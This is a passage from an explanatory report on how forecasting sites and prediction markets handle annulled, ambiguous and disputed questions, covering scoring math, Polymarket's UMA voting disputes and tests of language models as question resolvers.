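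Under annulment, the best forecast is 0.375 no matter how often the event happened in the borderline cases, many of which have a true answer that nobody can prove. The event's overall chance does depend on how often it happened in them. If it happened in three eighths of them, the same share as among the clear cases, the overall chance is also 0.375 and annulment does no harm. If it happened in all of them, as when troops enter a city and nobody counts them, the chance is 0.50. If it happened in none, the chance is 0.30.

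A general formula is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No. Let e be the chance that the event happens, a₁ the chance of annulment if it does, and a₀ the chance of annulment if it does not. Then

best odds = e/(1 − e) × (1 − a₁)/(1 − a₀).

When a₁ and a₀ are equal, the second fraction is 1 and the best forecast is e, even if the grader annuls most questions. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* similarly suggests that a refund ("N/A" on Manifold) may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under each answer.

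Metaculus applies this principle when it discards only part of a question's forecasts. After the event, it sometimes changes the closing date to an earlier one, so that forecasts made after the new date no longer count. It allows this for a rocket launch with an uncertain date, because knowing the date does little to help predict whether the launch will succeed, but not for a snap election, because governments tend to call one when they expect to win.

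### When only Yes can count

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. The grader always records Yes if it happens, but sometimes annuls the question if it does not.

| Chance of annulment if the event does not happen | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the only realistic results are Yes and Annulled. The best forecast would be 100% even if the event had a 1% chance, because the question counts only when the answer is Yes. Someone who honestly submitted 20% would then get a Brier score of 0.64, and someone who submitted 99% would get 0.0001. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards forecasting the probability of Yes given that the question counts, and readers can't learn from that how likely the event is.

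Metaculus annuls any question that has no clear way of resolving No, even if the event plainly happens. It worries that experienced users would otherwise learn to spot these questions and raise their forecasts. The policy removes the reward for guessing high, but it also leaves some questions unscored when their answers are obvious.

The Kyiv question became unbalanced while it was open. After the confused events of February 2022, a later and better documented entry of troops could have justified Yes, but nothing could have justified No, because the doubt about February would have remained. Administrators therefore could not leave the question open to see what happened later in the year. Forecasters do not seem to have exploited the imbalance in either example. The community forecast was 25% on Kyiv and 26% on the million-dollar loss, but anyone who expected a question either to resolve Yes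 or to go unscored should have forecast close to 100%.

Manifold had the same problem with a market on the 2024 US presidential election. After Joe Biden withdrew, traders realized that the market's format did not allow adding Kamala Harris. According to a commenter on the guide, moderators decided to refund trades only if Harris won, and changed the title to say so. From then on, a share in Donald Trump should have traded near its maximum regardless of his chance of beating Harris, because buyers would get their money back if she won.

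### Conditional questions

Some question formats are designed to annul forecasts. Metaculus' conditional pairs link two ordinary questions, a parent and a child. If the parent is "Will it rain today?" and the child is "Will it rain tomorrow?", forecasters give one probability of rain tomorrow if it rains today and another if it does not. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the second forecast and scores the first on whether it rains tomorrow.

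Someone who gives a 0.40 chance of rain today and a 0.24 chance of rain on both days should submit 0.24/0.40 = 0.60 for the first forecast. The formula is the same as before, but here the question's author wants to know the chance of Yes given that the question counts.

People can disagree about whether a question is conditional. A Manifold market was on whether the horse Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby, and Forte dropped out on the morning of the race. One commenter thought the market should have refunded its traders, since most people would take the question to be whether Forte would win if it ran. Another thought the answer was clearly No. If Forte had a 20% chance of dropping out and a 25% chance of winning if it ran, the right price was 25% if traders would be refunded when it dropped out, and 20% if the market would resolve No. Either version of the question is reasonable, but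 the market's author has to specify which one applies.

A conditional question also stops working if the forecast affects whether the condition is met. In the guide's example of the virtual reality headset, the would-be buyer might promise to refund traders, rather than settle at the market price, if the forecast leads them not to buy. Suppose the price is 40%, but a trader thinks there is only a 10% chance that the buyer would be happy with the headset. If the trader pushes the price down to 10%, the buyer doesn't buy, and the trader gets a refund but no profit. If other traders push the price back up and the buyer likes the headset, the trader loses money. Skeptics therefore have little reason to bet, so the price stays too high. The weather example avoids this problem because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

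### Refunds in prediction markets

A refund gives traders the same target as an unscored question, 0.375 in the running example, because a buyer who gets the purchase price back neither gains nor loses.

Annulling a question has harsher practical effects on Manifold than on a forecasting site, because Manifold reverses every trade as if it had never happened. Someone who bought at 30, sold at 60 and left the market loses the profit, which the guide says "invariably surprises people". Annulment also hurts traders who exploit price differences. Someone who buys Yes at 40 in one market and sells it at 45 in a near-identical market has a safe profit of 5 unless one of the markets is annulled. That market then refunds its trades, and the trader is left with an ordinary bet in the other.

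The possibility of a refund also gives losing traders a reason to lobby for one. The guide gives the example of someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and puts all their money on Yes. The creator collects if aliens arrive, and otherwise points out that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens, lets people argue about it, and then proposes that refunding everyone would be fairest.

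An ordinary trader can try a smaller version of this. Suppose Yes costs 10 cents and its true chance is 10%, so the bet is fair. If complaining gets the trader a refund in half of the cases that would otherwise be No, the trader gains 90 cents 10% of the time and loses 10 cents only 45% of the time. The expected profit is 4.5 cents on a 10-cent share. The guide treats traders' demands for a refund as a reason to be suspicious of one. That is a sensible default, but traders with an honest grievance also ask for refunds, so the demands alone don't show whether a refund is justified.

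### Augur and its Invalid outcome

Augur could not offer refunds for bad questions. Its shares were tokens that users could trade directly with one another, so the system had no control over the shares or the money and could not return them to their original owners (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015, *Augur*). When a market resolved Invalid, Augur instead paid the same amount for a share in every outcome. If a full set of shares cost C and there were N outcomes, each share paid C/N.

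In a market with two outcomes, this is a 50–50 resolution. It rewards anyone who holds shares that were going to lose. Someone who bought 1,000 such shares at 0.05 each would spend 50 and receive 500 if the market turned out to be invalid. A market's creator could profit this way by deliberately writing a flaw into the question and waiting for other people to bet on the likely outcome.

BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019) describes a market on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum at the end of March 2019. The market was invalid because its details specified the end of the day on March 31, but its listed expiry time was 1:59 p.m. Joey Krug, an Augur developer, estimated from memory that 95% of the misleading markets had a problem with the expiry date. He also said the scam was not widespread, and attributed the latest market to one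 known repeat offender.

To deter this, Augur required market creators to put down a "validity bond", which they lost if the market resolved Invalid. The bond was supposed to rise when invalid markets became more common. In the example above, it would have had to exceed 450 to remove the profit. Krug told BreakerMag that a bug kept the bonds from rising fast enough. The fix had to wait for an update to Augur's contracts, the programs that hold and pay out the money. The Next Web's *Cryptocurrency platform Augur can’t fix ‘invalid market’ scam without huge update* (2019) called the update "a brutal process".

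The second version of Augur introduced tradable Invalid shares. The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019) quotes the April 2019 announcement, and *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019) set out the new design that November. Yes and No shares now paid nothing in an invalid market, so traders could no longer profit there by buying the likely loser. A dishonest creator could still buy Invalid shares while they were cheap, but heavy buying would raise their price and show that the market was likely to be invalid. Krug expected the site to filter out such markets automatically, according to CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers “design flaw attack” for Augur prediction markets*.

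The change also made prices easier to interpret. In the running example, a Yes share was worth 0.40 under Augur's first design, the same as under midpoint coding. Under the second design, each share is worth the probability of its own outcome, and anyone can still calculate the probability of Yes given a valid market, 0.375, from the prices.

A separate question can provide similar information on a site without an Invalid outcome. Metaculus had one on whether the Kyiv question would resolve ambiguously. The 28 forecasters on that question put the chance at 50%, and it resolved Yes. If that forecast and the 25% forecast on the Kyiv question were from the same time, and forecasters followed their incentives, the chance of a clear Yes was only 12.5%.

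### Whether to annul

The main argument for annulment is fairness to people who read the criteria differently. Their combined forecast is of little use anyway, because it averages answers to different questions. Even the Manifold guide, which generally argues against refunds, accepts them when the creator changed the criteria after people had bet. It also accepts them when the creator announced in advance that a particular event would trigger a refund, as in a market on whether Biden would beat Trump that promises one if either dies before the election.

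However, annulling a question can waste a lot of work, because there is no score to show how good the forecasts were. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), a question about ordering through major AI interfaces, had about 1,300 forecasters when Metaculus annulled it, 20 days after it opened. Metaculus also annulled a question on when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, on which 185 people had forecast, with a community estimate of August 2032.

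Clarifying a question early can avoid the need to annul it, but this has drawbacks. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens, because they can affect people who have already forecast, and it usually notes any changes on the question's page. In a market, traders also have a reason not to ask for clarification. A commenter on the Manifold guide points out that if a trader spots a badly priced question and asks the creator what it means, someone else may read the reply first and take the profit. The trader may prefer to bet without asking and demand a refund if the ruling goes the wrong way.

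Administrators can also repair a question without changing its meaning. If a data source disappears, Metaculus by default looks for an equivalent one, but it does not always find one. A question on the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022 relied on a Microsoft report, but that year's edition left the figure out. Administrators found no substitute, and the question resolved Ambiguous.

When a question could be among the top 1% on the site in impact, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council in the criteria, a person or panel who will decide the outcome. As with any forced resolution, forecasters have to predict how someone will interpret the text, but here they know from the start who that will be. This seems better than annulment for a question that people will want answered even if events turn out to be messy, though it would be a lot of work for a minor question, such as one about Starbucks.

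### How often Metaculus annuls questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at approximately 8%. They use the figure as a benchmark for their own automated question writer, but don't say which years it covers or whether it includes questions labeled Ambiguous. They estimate their own rate at about 4%, based on three annulments among 100 questions that an expert checked. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the two rates differ. Their questions also had to resolve within about three months, while many on Metaculus run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

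Comparable rates for other platforms are scarce. Augur's contracts tracked the share of recent markets that resolved Invalid and used it to set the size of the validity bond. Krug's 95% figure is the share of misleading markets that had a faulty expiry date, not the share of markets that resolved Invalid.

An annulment rate of 8% would shift the best forecast on a typical question only modestly. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. For an event with a 30% chance, the best forecast is still 30% if annulment is equally likely whether or not the event happens. It would rise to 33% (0.30/0.92) if all the annulments fell on cases where the event did not happen, and drop to 24% (0.22/0.92) if they all fell on cases where it did.

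## How disputed outcomes are decided, and how often disputes arise

When an outcome on Metaculus is unclear, an administrator decides what to record. Polymarket lets people outside the company decide contested outcomes, and some of them have bet on the result.

### From a proposal to a vote

Polymarket moved its dispute resolution to UMA in 2022. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), outsourcing disputes strengthened its argument that it was a decentralized offshore system outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

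To settle a question, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, usually $750 according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Other people then have two hours to dispute the answer by putting down an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.

A first dispute resets the question, so someone has to propose an answer again and a new two-hour window opens. NexusFi, a site for traders, explains that this lets someone propose the right answer if the original was wrong, or the same answer again if the dispute was frivolous. A second dispute suggests that people really do disagree, so the question goes to a binding vote of UMA token holders.

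Voting takes 48 to 72 hours, according to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, and a voter's power depends on how many tokens they have staked, or locked up in the system. An answer needs 65% support. Voters can choose Yes, No, 50–50 or "too early", and none of the four refunds traders.

A vote takes much longer than a reset. Nechepurenko found that the median wait for a new proposal after a reset was 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the software version. After a second dispute, the median time to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days. Chepkova (2026) points out in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* that trading continues in the meantime, so people can bet on how the voters will decide.

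Originally anyone could propose an answer. Inexperienced users often did so too soon, lost their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA then built a version that can restrict proposals to approved addresses but still lets anyone dispute them. Nechepurenko reports that in November 2025, one address made 45% of proposals under the new version, and the top five made 71%. The first proposal matched the final answer in 99.9% of settled requests.

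Kalshi decides contested outcomes itself, under rules it files with the CFTC. A spokesperson told Devor (2026) that the company tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios". The Khamenei contract had a provision for death but still led to a lawsuit over $54 million, according to Yellow's *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market After Invoking 'Death Carveout'* (2026). Such provisions can't prevent disputes if traders don't know about them. Domer, a pseudonymous trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Devor that neither company had fully worked out its resolution process.

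Another exchange, Hyperliquid, settles contracts without a vote or a ruling by the operator. Its validators, the computers that maintain its blockchain, run automated newsfeed software that settles each contract at 1 or 0 from a source named in advance. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes this system, which prevents token holders from voting on their own bets. It works much better for questions with a reliable data feed, such as the price of a cryptocurrency, than for questions that need someone to interpret a word like "suit".

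### Clarifying the rules after trading starts

Polymarket can add to a question's rules while people are trading on it. Its documentation describes these additions as context that should not change the question's fundamental intent. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by question creators up to the end of November 2025, affecting 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of the total.

Nechepurenko paired each clarification with every request for an answer on the same question. A reset creates a second request, so some clarifications appear in more than one of the 1,711 pairs. In 83% of the pairs, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. In 99 pairs it came after a reset and before the next proposal, and in 51 it came after UMA had settled the request. This timing doesn't show that any of these late clarifications changed an outcome.

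A clarification can change the value of a share without any news about the event. In the running example, a Yes share is worth 30 cents if borderline cases count as No and 50 cents if they count as Yes. A trader who paid 40 cents because the rules could be read either way will gain or lose 10 cents when Polymarket picks a reading. If the borderline case has already happened, the clarification can determine whether the share pays $1 or nothing.

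It is hard to tell from these counts whether clarifications prevent disputes, because Polymarket presumably clarifies the questions that people are already arguing about. Clarified questions could therefore have a high dispute rate even if the clarifications helped.

### Three disputed markets

#### Zelenskyy's suit

The market on Zelenskyy's clothes depended on the vague word "suit." Its rules covered public appearances between May 22 and June 30, 2025, and traders could not agree on whether the tieless outfit he wore at the NATO summit qualified.

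Wen and colleagues recount that people proposed both Yes and No, and others disputed both. The question then went to UMA's voters, who chose No. Traders complained that the decision was subjective and that too few people controlled the vote. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected claims of manipulation.

Traders agreed on what Zelenskyy had worn, so more evidence would not have settled whether it was a suit. The rules needed to either define a suit or name a person to decide what counted as one.

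#### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. The company had not sold any since 2022, but on June 1 it disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31.

Traders holding Yes shares argued that the outcome should depend on the date of the sale, which the filing put before the deadline. The argument for No was that nobody outside the company could have confirmed the sale by then. Polymarket sided with No in a notice to voters, which The Defiant quotes: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify."

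By that point, people had disputed two proposals to resolve the market as No, and a Yes share cost about 12 cents. Because the company had confirmed the sale, the price reflected the chance that UMA's voters would accept late proof, which traders put at roughly one in eight.

The market resolved No on June 3. Versions of the same market with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 had already resolved Yes without a dispute. Someone who relied on Polymarket's records alone would conclude that Strategy's sale took place in June. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of a sale by the end of May would get a Brier score of 0.81 from the recorded outcome, even though Strategy had sold by then.

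Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York on July 3 for breach of contract and deceptive practices. They argue that the rules named information from Strategy as the main source and that the filing was such information, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They say Polymarket replaced a question about a sale with one about public confirmation of a sale. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that they want the $1 per share that a Yes would have paid, triple damages and an injunction. Polymarket had not responded publicly when that article appeared.

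#### The Iran peace deal

The largest of the three disputes was over whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, 2026. The rules required an agreement stating that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signaling a lasting end to them, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Temporary agreements did not count.

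Just before the deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. It provided for an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Traders holding Yes shares cited the word "permanent" and public statements from both governments. Traders holding No shares argued that the agreement was interim because it left Iran's nuclear program and US sanctions to later talks.

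They also argued that the formal signing took place on June 17, two days late. This argument seems weaker because CTech reports that the rules accepted either an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments. The harder question was whether the governments had confirmed a permanent deal or only progress towards one.

The market resolved Yes, the answer that more than 99% of the voting power had backed while the vote was still open. The rules concerned the content of the agreement, not whether the peace would last, so the result looks strange beside the events around it. On June 17, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would resume bombing if the memorandum proved unsatisfactory, and CTech describes further attacks by both sides in the weeks after the deadline.

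Losing traders told CTech that Polymarket had ignored repeated requests to review the decision and that they intended to take legal action. By then, people had traded $479 million across all the deadlines, including $177 million on the June 15 contract.

### The letter of the rules and the intent

Disputes like these raise the question of whether a resolver should follow the literal wording of the rules or the intent behind the question. The wording has the advantage that traders can check it before they bet, unlike the author's intent. Thousands of traders may never have shared a single intention, and appealing to intent also gives voters more room to favor the answer they have bet on.

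The argument for deciding disputes by the question writer's intent is that no writer can foresee every outcome. A literal reading can produce a result that nobody wanted, as it did for the North Korean missile test that the US Department of Defense would not confirm. Literal readings also reward people for finding flaws in the wording instead of forecasting the event.

Neither principle explains all three rulings. The literal meaning of "suit" was itself disputed, so a closer reading could not settle that case. In the Strategy market, the ordinary meaning of "sells" and the apparent purpose of the question both supported Yes, but the market resolved to No because of a rule about when the proof had to exist. The Iran ruling fits the wording of the memorandum better than the idea of a permanent peace.

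A market needs some time limit on proof, because it could never safely resolve No if a disclosure could arrive at any time. But the rules could have allowed a week or two after the deadline for filings to appear, or stated from the start that only sales confirmed by May 31 would count. Wood and Bush allege that traders learned of the time limit after the sale, which would make it much harder to justify.

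For a forecaster, the resolver's consistency matters more than which principle the resolver follows. In the running example, if the resolver is equally likely to count a borderline case as Yes or No, the best forecast is 0.40, as under midpoint coding, and its expected Brier score is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. If the resolver announced beforehand how borderline cases would be counted, the forecaster would submit 0.30 for No or 0.50 for Yes, with expected scores of 0.21 and 0.25, which average 0.23. Knowing this in advance therefore improves the expected score by 0.01 on average.

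If both readings are equally likely, this gain is b²/4, where b is the chance of a borderline case. The gain is small when the outcome will probably be clear. Once a borderline case has occurred, b is 1 and the gain is 0.25, the difference between a perfect score and the score for a 50% forecast. Forecasters can try to predict the reading from past rulings, but the Strategy and Iran markets would not have helped them much, because voters decided both in the same month and read the Strategy rules narrowly but the Iran rules broadly.

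### How often people dispute an outcome

Published dispute rates range from well under 1% to nearly 2%, partly because people count different things. Nechepurenko provides enough detail to calculate several of these rates from one set of blockchain records, which ends on November 30, 2025. The last row of the table comes from Wen and colleagues, who counted markets on Polymarket's website a month earlier.

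| Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| About 1,350 questions with a disputed first request | 182,671 questions sent to UMA | 0.7% |
| 253 disputes of a reopened request | 182,671 questions sent to UMA | 0.14% |
| 558 markets with at least one dispute | 140,582 listed markets | 0.4% |

The first row counts a question twice if people disputed it both before and after a reset. The second row removes these repeats. The third row is closest to the share of questions that needed a binding vote, and it is similar to the 0.2% of contracts that Polymarket says reach a vote.

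Wen and colleagues' rate is lower partly because their total includes markets that were still open, which nobody had yet tried to resolve. They also found only 558 disputed markets, while the blockchain records imply about 1,350. They searched for the word "disputed" in a status field supplied by Polymarket, which may be missing some older disputes.

UMA has reported a dispute rate of 1.67% for an earlier period. A higher rate in the past would fit Nechepurenko's figures for different versions of the software that connects Polymarket to UMA. People disputed 2.6% of first proposals under version 2, 0.8% under version 3.1 and 0.3% under version 4, which came into use in August 2025 with the system for approving proposers. Fewer careless proposals could explain the drop, or a change in the kinds of questions Polymarket lists.

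Disputes have kept increasing as the platform has grown. Finance Magnates reported that more than 1,150 markets had gone to dispute in 2026 by about the end of May, more than in all of 2025. Determining whether the dispute rate has risen would also require the number of markets resolved over the same months.

The number of disputes also understates the number of borderline outcomes, because disputing is expensive. Suppose a trader would gain $100 if a proposed answer were overturned but would lose the $750 bond if the dispute failed. If we ignore any reward for a successful dispute, disputing is worthwhile only if the trader is at least 88% sure of winning (750/850). In a small market, a doubtful answer may stand because nobody has enough money at stake to challenge it.

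Large markets are disputed more often than small ones, so disputed markets probably account for a larger fraction of trading than of questions. Wen and colleagues found $972 million of trading in disputed markets, an average of about $1.7 million per market. More than a fifth of it came from the market on Zelenskyy's suit. They don't give the total for all markets, so the fraction of trading that was in dispute can't be calculated from their figures. Trading volume also overstates the money at risk, because traders can buy and sell the same share many times.

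Kalshi does not appear to publish a comparable dispute rate. It handles complaints internally, whereas each Polymarket dispute is recorded publicly on a blockchain, so outsiders can count them.

### What the votes decided

Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 decisions from UMA's voting records through May 2026. "Unknown" is the answer that produces a 50–50 payout.

| Decision | Votes | Share of all votes | Share without "too early" |
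|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% | – |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% | 53.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% | 41.8% |
| Unknown (50–50) | 68 | 2.05% | 4.4% |

More than half of the disputes were therefore about timing. A question on whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve Yes as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve No until the date has passed. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* shows one such vote, on whether Trump would announce a reduction in tariffs on China by May 22, 2026. All the votes revealed at that point were for "too early".

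A premature proposal usually reflects a mistake by the proposer rather than a badly written question. If the same breakdown applies to the 1% of proposals that people dispute, fewer than half a percent of all proposals lead to a disagreement about the answer itself. Some of those proposals are also plain errors, so an even smaller share involves a borderline outcome.

The 3,323 votes far outnumber the 253 disputes of reopened requests that Nechepurenko found, even allowing for the extra six months. This is probably because UMA's voters also rule on the original request after a first dispute, when a new request has replaced it. Betmoar's dashboard, for example, listed seven disputed markets and six hidden "older versions". If this explanation is right, the table describes disputes in general, including many that ended when someone proposed an answer at a better time.

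In disputed Polymarket markets, only 4.4% of the votes that gave a final answer were for 50–50, and the rest were for Yes or No. The records leave out 50–50 proposals that nobody disputed, so they can't show how often Polymarket uses that outcome overall.

Voters chose Yes in 56% of the votes that ended in Yes or No, so they don't treat No as the default for doubtful cases. A trader who bet No on the Iran deal because it wasn't a clear Yes would have lost money.

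### Who votes

A few people hold most of the voting power. Bloomberg found that nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes, according to Chepkova. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets, according to The Defiant.

An answer needs 65% support, so wallets with just over half of the votes could block any answer they opposed but could not force a decision by themselves.

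The Iran vote shows why concentrated voting power alone doesn't prove that a few people decided the result. Omer Agniyahu, a trader who lost about $2,300, calculated that the seven largest voters had 50.3% of the voting power and all chose Yes. He told CTech that seven participants had effectively decided the market. But if 99% of all the voting power backed Yes, then so did about 98% of the voting power held by everyone else. Yes would still have won without the seven, unless smaller voters had been following their lead.

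Voters can also have money on the result, which UMA's rules do not forbid. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and found that about one dispute in five had at least one voter with a stake in the outcome. That measure is rough, because it counts a dispute even if the voter had too few tokens to affect the result, and it misses anyone who trades through a wallet that investigators can't connect to them. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) cites an analysis of the Iran vote which found that, among 565 voters, at least three wallets had bet on Yes and voted Yes.

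Attacking a vote could be profitable even when the facts are clear. Once an outcome is known, shares in the losing answer cost almost nothing. Someone who controls the vote can buy them, vote for the wrong answer and collect a dollar for each. Liu and colleagues describe a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. No qualifying agreement existed, but the market resolved Yes.

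UMA relies partly on the idea that voters won't corrupt its decisions because doing so would reduce the value of their own tokens. Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 disputed markets and found 24 in which the potential gain from a false result was greater than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

One proposal would let anyone who believes a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the tokens of voters who backed an incorrect answer. Voters would also receive a payment for checking the evidence. In a simulation that assumed an average checking cost of $1 per voter, $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets the system could secure.

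This plan would help in a case like the mineral deal, where the reviewer could establish that the answer was false. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets from it because those markets have no correct answer that would justify punishing a voter. UMA's existing deterrent is weaker in borderline cases for the same reason, so conflicts of interest are hardest to police there. A voter who knowingly reports a false election result risks being caught and damaging the token, but one who holds No shares and decides that Zelenskyy's outfit was not a suit can defend that vote as an honest opinion.

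## Language models as resolvers

UMA's voters take days to settle a dispute, and some of them have bet on the outcome. A language model has no bets and can search the web at any hour, so researchers and exchanges have begun to test models as resolvers.

### The FutureSearch system

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch needed a resolver for the 1,499 questions that their automated question writer produced in autumn 2025. The questions were due to resolve by the end of December, and the team ran the resolver in mid-January 2026.

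For each question, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web separately and gave an answer. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. If all three agreed, their answer stood. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), which went to a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Where two of the Gemini agents had agreed, Opus gave the same answer as them 74% of the time. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5.

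An expert forecaster carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. The system had recorded one Yes that should have been No and one No that should have been Yes, and it had answered Yes or No to two questions that it should have annulled. Three of the 100 needed annulment because the source named in the criteria lacked the required data, and the system annulled one of them. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection in one case, and in the other two the question writer had named a source that did not publish the data.

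The paper's estimates are slightly higher than these raw counts because Bosse and colleagues start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k cases in n questions, their estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Three annulments in 100 questions give 4/102, or 3.9%, and four errors give 5/102, or 4.9%. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The system caught one of three needed annulments, which probably overstates how well it detects them. If 3.9% of all 1,499 questions needed annulment, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled 5. Even at 1.1%, the lower end of the paper's interval, about 16 questions would have needed annulment.

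Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. At that pace, one person would need about 325 hours to check the full set, which is why a language model resolver is appealing even though it is wrong 5% of the time.

### Reluctance to annul

All five annulments came from Opus. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini looked at the site in January, found a "last updated" date inside the window, and resolved the question. Depending on the prompt, Opus either determined that the current page could not settle the question or found archived copies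 from the right dates.

The design also left little room for annulment. Opus saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so a question that all three wrongly answered No never reached it. The published prompt specifies a resolution "to YES or NO", allows only True or False in the answer field, and mentions annulment only in the fields where the agent defends its answer and lists possible weaknesses. Opus still annulled some questions, so the wording can't be the whole explanation unless the researchers changed it for Opus, and they say they used the prompt "with slight modifications".

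Fact-checking research suggests that other models share Gemini's problem. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models real claims and evidence collected by human annotators. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. On 150 claims labeled as conflicting, the models answered "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time, even though the prompt explained when to use "conflicting", prohibited labeling such cases as refuted, and gave three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, they did so 59% to 64% of the time.

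The models could often identify the conflict. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models said it was for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. Xu suggests, but did not test, that training may be responsible, because ordinary accuracy scoring gives no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for a wrong answer. Nobody has independently validated the "conflicting" labels, so some of the models' verdicts may be defensible.

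Other models err in the opposite direction. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested models on 300 claims from the same collection. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will annul the right questions. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, though a model may have remembered some of those answers from training.

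When a resolver won't annul questions, forecasters face forced resolution even though the rules provide for annulment. In the running example, a forecaster who trusts the rules submits 0.375. If the resolver records every borderline case as No, the best forecast is 0.30, and submitting 0.375 instead worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0056.

### Agreement with UMA's votes

Wen and colleagues tested five models on harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved. They asked each model three times how each market should resolve under its rules, took the majority answer, and compared it with the final resolution.

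| Model | Agreed with the final resolution | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The prompt included an instruction to use only information from before UMA's decision. If nothing else enforced this, a search could still have turned up the ruling or news stories about it, which would have inflated the models' agreement with UMA.

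Disputed markets also include many easy ones. More than half of UMA's dispute votes end with the answer "too early", and the correct resolution may be obvious once the event is over. If half of the 259 markets were easy in this way and DeepSeek got all of them right, it agreed with UMA on only about 79% of the others.

The 89.6% agreement rate measures how well a model predicts UMA's votes, which is different from accuracy when the votes themselves are contested. In the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), although the company had sold bitcoin before the deadline. A model that answered Yes, in agreement with the company's own filing, would be marked wrong. In the market on Ukraine's mineral deal, a model would have to report a deal that did not exist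 to agree with the voters. The agreement rate is useful to a trader, but it can't show whether a model would resolve disputes better than the voters do, because correcting their mistakes counts as an error. A fairer test would have independent experts rule on the same markets without knowing how UMA had voted.

The same study tested whether models could predict disputes from the rules alone. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 34% of the disputed markets and about 20% of the undisputed ones. Its performance looks even weaker at the study's overall dispute rate of 0.4%, where fewer than one in a hundred flagged markets would end in a dispute.

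### Combining several models

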